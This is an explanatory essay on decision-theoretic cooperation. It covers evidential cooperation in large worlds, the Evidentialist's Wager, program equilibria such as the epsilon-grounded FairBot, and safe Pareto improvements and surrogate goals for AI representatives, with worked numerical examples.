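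However, his own example calculation works like the second row of the table. In it, *n* perfectly correlated agents each choose between a benefit *b*ᵤ for themselves and a benefit *b*ₒ for each of *k* agents picked at random. If they all help others, each can expect to receive *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*ₒ = *kb*ₒ, so helping is better when *kb*ₒ > *b*ᵤ, regardless of the number of agents. If the correlation were only 1%, the expected help would be about a hundredth as large, again regardless of the number of agents.

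Having more agents does help if many of them share each set of values, because anything that promotes those values anywhere then counts in full for all of them. But your choice is also evidence about what agents who share your values will do, and when they cooperate, they benefit other values instead of yours. Suppose a million distant agents share your values and a million have different ones. Each can produce 1 for its own values or 3 for the others'. If you cooperate, the probability of cooperation rises by 0.5 percentage points for agents with different values and by 1 percentage point for agents with yours. The expected gain for your values is 3 × 5,000 = 15,000 and the expected loss is about 10,000, so you should cooperate. If the increase among agents with different values were only 0.1 percentage points, the gain would be 3,000 and you should not cooperate.

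With enough agents, even tiny correlations can justify cooperating. The case for cooperating depends on how strongly your choice correlates with the choices of agents who have different values, compared with those of agents who share yours.

Treutlein reaches a similar condition in a more general model, in which agents are unsure what others want and can do. Each agent multiplies what it would gain from other types of agent by the probability that a distant agent is of those types, and what its own type would give up by the probability that a distant agent is of its own type. With two types, perfect correlation, a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, cooperating is worthwhile if fewer than three-quarters of distant agents are of the agent's own type. Treutlein also finds that gains from trade can shrink quickly as each side becomes less confident that the other exists. If spending on a goal has square-root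 returns, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of that confidence.

### Are the right agents correlated?

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Jim Buhler makes a similar case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023). He says two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, similar ways of forming beliefs and similar evidence. Even the same person might respond differently to an argument on another day, depending on her mood or who presented it. Buhler concludes that the agents correlated with you probably either share your values or have values that you can't predict.

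Chi Nguyen and a co-author defend ECL in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of objections and replies. In the comments, Nguyen says that agents can all face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone who does ECL, and that this choice looks much the same whatever an agent values or can do. One commenter calls this claim "a huge crux" and is unconvinced. Another points out that if two agents were alike until one took up ECL, taking it up may have ended the similarity.

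In *Implications of ECL*, a 2023 essay on how ECL should change people's priorities, Finnveden is unsure how much your decisions tell you about people with different values. The argument for ECL is nearly the same whatever your values are, which suggests that your response to it is evidence about everyone who considers it. But it may be stronger evidence about people especially like you, who may tend to share your values. Finnveden guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. At exactly 10%, with equal numbers in each group, you should cooperate only when you can help others' values more than ten times as effectively as your own. The choice between suffering and art meets that standard, but the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 and 3 does not. The practical case for ECL depends on this ratio, which nobody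 has a way to measure.

Oesterheld expects few distant agents to be inclined to do the opposite of what you do. One reason is that if you learned that a randomly chosen agent cooperates, you would normally raise your estimate of how many others do. Three or more agents also can't all oppose one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. In a group of *n* agents, the average covariance between two agents' choices, a measure of how far they vary together, can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is almost zero for large groups.

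### When information removes the reason to cooperate

In another of Oesterheld's examples, you are about to mail your answer, C, to Hofstadter when a postal worker stops you. Postal workers have become almost perfect at predicting the players, and this one tells you that 18 of the other 19 will answer D. Your own answer now gives you almost no further evidence about theirs. C would earn you $2 and D $7, so under EDT you switch to D. The other players hear similar predictions and switch too, which is why the predictions are right. Each player benefits from the information, but everyone would be better off if nobody had it.

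Oesterheld's solution is to commit to cooperating before you hear the prediction, or to follow an updateless theory and act as though you had committed. He illustrates it with a reliable predictor that tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expects that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Once you have seen tails, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing, but Oesterheld thinks you should still pay.

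DiGiovanni rejects this kind of reasoning. He says he cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to be bound by what he would have committed to before he knew which world was real.

The problem remains for someone who follows ordinary EDT. ECL works best if you know a lot about what distant agents want and little about what they will decide. Finnveden worries that people or AI systems could lose influence by learning too much too early. He suggests it might be wise to steer early AI systems away from the subject until they and humans can handle it better.

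### Choosing the compromise

In Hofstadter's game, everyone has the same two options, so it is obvious what cooperating means. Oesterheld uses cake to show what happens otherwise. Three players who reason alike can send each other cake but cannot communicate:

| | Starts with | Tastes | Value at the start | Value after one possible trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | Vanilla counts double | 3 | 5 (1 strawberry, 2 vanilla) |
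| Player 2 | 3 vanilla | Strawberry counts four times | 3 | 4 (1 strawberry) |
| Player 3 | 1 strawberry | Likes both equally | 1 | 2 (2 vanilla) |

Everyone gains from this trade, but infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone. So if you send player 2 some strawberry cake, it is unclear how much vanilla you should expect in return.

Oesterheld proposes that every cooperator maximize the same compromise utility function. He requires only that if everyone likes one plan at least as much as another, the compromise function must rank the first at least as high. The economist John Harsanyi's theorem then implies that this function is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If those utilities add up across distant regions, as total but not average happiness does, each cooperator can maximize the sum in its own region without coordinating with anyone.

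The weights should be impartial. If you and a partner in the same position each favor your own values slightly, you will both pass up chances to give the other a little more than you lose, and both end up worse off. Treutlein proves that, under fairly general conditions, the outcome is inefficient unless everyone uses the same weights.

The weights are harder to choose, because utilities have no natural common scale. Player 2's utilities would represent the same preferences if they were all multiplied by 100, but they would then dominate the sum. One of Oesterheld's suggestions is to rescale everyone's utilities to have the same variance. Treutlein objects with a case in which one player can give up 1 unit of utility to provide another with 3, and the other can't help in return. Both players' utilities have the same variance, so the compromise requires the gift, and the giver is worse off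 than with no compromise. Oesterheld can reply that you would want impartial weights if you didn't yet know which player you would be. Treutlein answers that agents always have some beliefs about their position and won't join a compromise they expect to lose from.

Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without a deal. In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns in each place, so *y* units spent in one place are worth √(2*y*) to him. If they ignore each other, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. In the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.85.

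Economists know this solution well and can derive it from a few plausible principles, so Treutlein thinks similar reasoners might settle on it independently. But the solution depends on what would happen without a deal, which is unclear when nobody is negotiating. Some groups may also do better by cooperating only among themselves. If everyone else would then pursue their own goals, sometimes no compromise gives every group a reason to stay.

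### Whom to help, and how

ECL gives us reason to help only some agents. They must cooperate for superrational reasons, since our choice is no evidence about agents who don't. They must care about what happens in our part of the universe, or nothing we do here will matter to them. We must also have some idea of what they value and be able to promote it.

Oesterheld admits that we know far too little about alien values to say, for example, how ECL bears on abortion or mass surveillance. He thinks we can still get weak evidence about those values from how biological and cultural evolution shape values. Gloor suggests treating the values we find on Earth as a rough sample, so that a basic version of ECL would mean cooperating as fully as possible with people whose values differ from ours.

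Oesterheld's practical advice is therefore fairly general. He recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He says the most important step may be to ensure that future superintelligent AI reasons correctly about decision theory, since it would be much better at working out what distant agents want. He advises against devoting many resources to winning people over to your own values, because if you do, you should expect people with rival values elsewhere to do the same.

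Finnveden applies this to people concerned with the long-term future, some of whom mainly want to create good things and others mainly to prevent suffering. He thinks the two groups should help each other when it takes little sacrifice, and avoid actions that would greatly harm the other group's goals. ECL also makes it less important to prevent human extinction from causes other than AI, because aliens would settle some of the space that humanity left empty. He thinks this effect is small, because he estimates that aliens would never reach about a third of that space.

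Buhler thinks that people who act on guesses about alien values are more likely to waste their effort than to gain from trade. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who suspects that such efforts "will end up looking very misguided in hindsight," even if the decision theory behind them is right. This is a bigger problem for anyone who would give up an important project because of ECL than for Oesterheld's main recommendations, because there are other good reasons to promote cooperation and moral reflection.

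Work on ECL has continued on a small scale. CLR's *Overview* of the subject lists nine pieces from 2023, including Treutlein's model and several by Finnveden, and others from 2024 and 2025. But it notes that ECL "is not currently one of our research priorities."

### The Evidentialist's Wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* argues that an altruist who thinks CDT is probably correct may still have reason to act on EDT. Oesterheld wrote the paper with MacAskill, Vallinder, Treutlein and Carl Shulman.

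They begin with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain doses of a cure for a fatal disease. The first box certainly holds one dose. The second holds ten if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected you to take only that box, and none otherwise. Under EDT, taking only the second box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves one more life than taking only the second.

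Suppose you are 1% confident in EDT and 99% confident in CDT. If you weigh the stakes by these probabilities, one-boxing scores 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and two-boxing scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so you take both boxes. Now suppose that many other people face the same problem, and that your taking one box is evidence that each of them is 1 percentage point more likely to do so. Under EDT, each person adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes. Under CDT, they add nothing, because your choice doesn't affect them. With 1,025 such people, the stakes under EDT reach 99 lives, and both options score 0.99. With more people, one-boxing scores higher, so you take one box.

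The argument applies only to altruists, since someone who wanted the cure just for herself wouldn't count the lives that others save. It also assumes that you should hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues support this with a case in which one-boxing might save a million lives and two-boxing adds only a stick of gum. Most people would take one box there, even if they lean toward CDT. But you also need a theory of how to hedge, and if you are uncertain about that theory, you need another one, and so on without end. The paper leaves this problem open.

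Comparing the stakes requires a common scale. EDT and CDT differ only in which probabilities they use, so MacAskill and colleagues measure both by the same values. This scale can favor CDT as well as EDT. Suppose two-boxing would cause an extra $10,000 to go to charity. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, always chooses as you do, and gives to a cause that undoes the good your charity does. The twin lowers the stakes under EDT from $9,600 to $4,800, while the stakes under CDT remain $10,000.

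If more people tended to choose the opposite of what you choose than the same, EDT would recommend taking both boxes. The stakes would still be higher under EDT, so EDT would still determine what you should do. CDT would determine the choice only if the two groups were almost exactly balanced, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

An infinite universe causes more trouble, because infinitely many people are saved whatever you do. One solution is to compare the expected value of each option within larger and larger regions around you. One-boxing has the higher expected value in every region above a certain size, even if you give EDT only a tiny probability. But this method can conflict with the principle that a world is at least as good as another if everyone in it is at least as well off. Every known way of comparing infinite worlds has serious problems, and Gloor points out that these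 problems affect most theories that add up value, not just ECL.

The wager doesn't settle whether to engage in ECL. In the example, the correlated people all want to save lives, so you value their success fully and nobody has to compromise. ECL involves working for other agents' values, and even someone certain of EDT would first need to know how strongly she is correlated with those agents. Nguyen and her co-author also share some of the discomfort about such wagers. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, they accept that a person who is nearly certain of CDT could reasonably refuse to base her decision on a theory she finds absurd, but they don't think anyone should be that certain of CDT.

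## Cooperation between AI systems that can inspect or instruct each other

ECL concerns agents that may know almost nothing about each other, but AI systems could know a great deal about each other, because one system may be a copy of another, simulate it or read its code. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Conitzer and Oesterheld call for a game theory of such agents and argue that bad interactions between AI systems are a safety problem in their own right.

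Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 9% in a very short time and high-speed trading programs played a major role. They also give an example in which each system is almost perfectly aligned with human aims and the result is still terrible. Two AI agents each provide half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker half, and people care only about its quality. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number, or 2 for a tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, which gives the other a reason to drop to 5, and so on. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose 0 and get 2 each. Aligning each system separately is therefore not always enough, although the example doesn't show how often real systems will face such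 a game.

Game theorists usually explain cooperation by repetition, since players who will meet again can punish each other. But some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. Software makes other routes to cooperation possible. Two people may use copies of the same AI agent, and these copies would cooperate with each other if they followed evidential decision theory (EDT). A regulator could run trading programs in a fake exchange and fine any that use a harmful strategy. A program that can't tell the fake exchange from the real one then has a reason to avoid the strategy in both.

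### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose two charitable funds each have $10,000 to spend. Both value climate work at 2 units per dollar, whoever pays for it. Each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar and doesn't care about the other town's streets. Each fund gets 30,000 units if both clean streets and 40,000 if both pay for climate work. But a fund that cleans streets while the other pays for climate work gets 50,000, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If AI systems with public code manage the funds, each system's choice can depend on the other's code.

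Game theorists model this as a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then acts. A Nash equilibrium of this game is called a program equilibrium, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004 for an idea that dates back to 1984. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where you keep 1 or give the other player 3, two players who submit this program get 3 each. If one player submits it and the other submits anything else, the other faces defection and gets at most 1.

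However, the players must agree on the exact text. If one of them adds a space, or writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate," the two programs defect against each other. The charitable funds might also need different code for their different causes.

### The epsilon-grounded FairBot

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. It could simulate the opponent and copy its choice, but two programs that do this will simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, published in 2019, solves this problem. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's choice.

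When two FairBots meet, the first will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. Each level has a probability ε of ending the chain, so the average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 if ε is 1%. The innermost program cooperates, and each program above it copies the one it simulated, so both players cooperate.

To see why nobody gains by submitting something else, consider an opponent that cooperates with probability *p*. It can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both. The FairBot therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the opponent's expected payoff is

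(1 − *p*) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

This increases with *p* whenever ε is below two-thirds. At ε = 1%, always defecting earns 1.03 and always cooperating earns 3.

The FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which earns it 3 when defecting would earn it 4. Filan thought this was a real weakness, since many things in the world are not agents and some people submit badly designed programs. Oesterheld replied that whether it is a weakness depends on who wrote the opponent. A strategist might randomize between an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. If your program exploited the first, the second would not cooperate with it. He agreed that it would be better to defect whenever the opponent would cooperate anyway, but it is hard to define what an opponent would do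 if your program acted differently from the way it actually does.

### Proofs and simulations

Other programs look for proofs about their opponents. A simple one searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too, and cooperates if it finds one. The proof is trivial when the opponent is an exact copy, and it still holds if the two programs' code differs by a few spaces.

An earlier design, from 2014, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two of these programs cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that the two programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable,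 so the programs cooperate. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of this works even if the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length.

Proof-based programs avoid the FairBot's long chains of simulations, which Filan considers wasteful. But it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas simulating one only requires running it. The two kinds of program can cooperate with each other, because the simple proof-based program can prove that if it cooperates, the FairBot will too. The FairBot either cooperates immediately or copies the other program's action.

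### What simulation can and cannot sustain

The original FairBot design doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, the simulations multiply faster than they end. At ε = 1%, the process has about a 1% chance of finishing.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by controlling the simulations' random numbers. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and acts immediately if the first is below ε. Otherwise, it simulates all the players on shortened versions of the same list. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.05. The program simulates everyone on the list starting at 0.05, where they act immediately, and on the list starting at 0.4. It then chooses its own action based on what they did. Every chain of simulations ends at the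 first number below ε, so the process finishes. The simulations amount to an imaginary repeated game, in which a program can detect who defected first and punish them.

If all the programs share one list, they can sustain any average payoffs possible in the game, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit them to by punishing them. But the players must coordinate on a source of randomness, and preferably on ε as well.

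Without a shared list, simulation can sustain less. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. Pirate 1 can defect and take 14, leaving any cooperators with nothing. Pirates can also hire a lawyer, and if two of them do, everyone gets 9. If pirate 1 defects three-quarters of the time, each of the others detects this in simulation at most three-quarters of the time, and because they use different random numbers, they often disagree about whether to punish. Both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time, so pirate 1 averages at least 10.75. If they punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

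Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation among these pirates without shared randomness. Cooperation is easier in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 and 3. In those games, even programs with only private randomness can sustain any payoffs that independent choices can produce, as long as every player gets more than they would if punished. Researchers do not yet know exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain in other games.

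Vojtěch Kovařík, with Oesterheld and Conitzer, has studied games in which one player can pay to simulate another. Suppose you can keep $10 or give it to someone who will receive $30 and may return $15. Normally they have no reason to return anything, so you keep your money. If you can pay $1 to simulate them and find out what they will do, there is an equilibrium in which you simulate them half the time and otherwise trust them, and they return the money 90% of the time. You both gain, averaging $13.50 for you and $15 for them. They still cheat sometimes because you would stop paying to check if they were always honest. In later work, Kovařík and his coauthors gave the players a joint device that simulates their whole interaction, which makes as wide a range of outcomes possible as a shared list does.

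### Seeing only how similar the other agent is

Oesterheld expects that agents will usually not see each other's full code, partly because their owners will want to keep it secret. In a paper at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, he, Treutlein and colleagues let each agent see only a single number measuring how different the two agents are. An agent can cooperate when the number is low and defect when it is high. Their main theorem is that, with a suitable measure of difference, this allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code.

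They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. Networks that started from random settings tended to learn to defect, so the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents. After this pretraining, networks could keep cooperating even as each learned to do as well as possible for itself.

Cooperation breaks down if the measure is too noisy. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 and 3, suppose two copies of an agent cooperate when they recognize each other as similar, which happens 90% of the time, and defect otherwise. Each then averages 2.8. An agent that always defects against them averages 1 + 3*f*, where *f* is the probability that it passes as similar, so always defecting gives the higher average if *f* is above 60%.

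### Safe Pareto improvements

Even when cooperation is possible, it can take different forms. In the prisoner's dilemma, there is a program equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.4, and both do better than under mutual defection. The players will prefer different equilibria, and if they hold out for incompatible ones, both may end up worse off.

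In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer look for improvements that don't require anyone to settle this disagreement. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert between them, and each leaves the decision to a representative. A country may demand the desert or refrain, and may raise an army or not. An armed country gains 5 and costs its neighbor 5 if the neighbor is unarmed, so both will arm. That leaves the following game:

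| Aliceland's payoff, Bobbesia's payoff | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries change their instructions so that neither representative may raise an army and each must treat a clash of demands as worth −3, even though a clash without armies is harmless and leaves each country with 1. The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. The payoffs in every other case are unchanged.

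Suppose each representative would demand the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium. War would then break out one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. If Aliceland's representative would always demand the desert and Bobbesia's would always refrain, the new instructions leave both payoffs unchanged. The countries don't need to know how their representatives would play, because the new instructions make neither country worse off in any case.

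Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption holds only if the representatives fully adopt their new instructions. A representative who still cared about the country's real payoffs might be more likely to make demands, knowing that a clash would be harmless. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone could lose 5.

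This work grew out of an idea for protecting AI systems against threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the center in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post. For example, an AI might be made to dislike platinum spheres of one exact diameter slightly more than whatever a blackmailer would otherwise threaten. The blackmailer then does better by threatening to make such a sphere. The AI gives in as often as before, but carrying out the threat produces only a harmless sphere.

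### Commitment, verification and choice

Being able to make binding commitments is itself dangerous. In its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before learning what the other has done.

Making conflict less harmful may also encourage higher demands. A cautious party might therefore take part only if its counterpart would make the same demands whether or not the party took part. A stricter condition is that the counterpart would also make the same demands if it knew in advance that the party would refuse. A counterpart that always demands 60% meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that any conflict would be real. CLR says it is unsettled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

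Both conditions are hard to verify because they concern what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. CLR is investigating whether surrogate goals avoid this problem, since a counterpart might only need to check that the AI's goal has changed.

The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the desert dispute, both countries would prefer 2 for Aliceland and 0 for Bobbesia to war, but both would also prefer 0 for Aliceland and 2 for Bobbesia to war, so choosing what should replace war can become another bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part in the same improvement, one that leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully conceded to the others' demands. CLR notes that these results assume simultaneous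 commitments, verifiable knowledge of how each agent would have responded to other commitments, and particular beliefs about agents who refuse to take part.

### Promises that others can check

It may be impossible to verify that a representative is acting on altered goals, especially if the people making the decision have a stake in it. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore study promises that outsiders can check by watching the players' actions. Courts could enforce such promises, and the players wouldn't need representatives.

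In one of their examples, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. By default, each claims the disputed part, either by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. They can instead agree to write their choices on paper, reveal them together and then take real actions according to a fixed rule that uses public coin tosses:

| Choices on paper | Default payoffs | Expected payoffs under the agreement |
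|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the game has the same structure and the countries should make the same choices as before. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 where their formula gives −4.) If both write "navy," they toss a coin to decide between joint control and war, so a country that loses the toss must keep a promise to fight. The agreement reduces the risk of war but does not remove it.

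This method doesn't work for the desert dispute, because a country's payoff of 2 or 0 can't rise without lowering the other's, so the rule would have to leave both numbers unchanged. A rule that only multiplies payoffs by one constant and adds another can't keep 2 and 0 fixed while raising −3. But if both sides could credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they could commit to replacing war with a peaceful outcome and leaving everything else as it was. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such commitments can produce a safe Pareto improvement whenever the default game has an outcome that could be improved for at least one player without making any other worse off.

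Finding improvements can also be hard. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider someone who must choose which game others will play and has only assumptions about how the outcomes of different games correspond. They represent these assumptions as a binary constraint structure, a network in which each link restricts which outcomes of two games can correspond. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good in every case that the links allow.

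For arbitrary assumptions, checking this is co-NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. But for natural assumptions, including the two used in the desert dispute, a computer can efficiently check a given list of games by combining links step by step. For example, if war in game A corresponds to a clash in game B, and a clash in B to a settlement in game C, then war in A corresponds to a settlement in C. The search remains hard when the players can give their representatives any goals, because there are then so many possible games.
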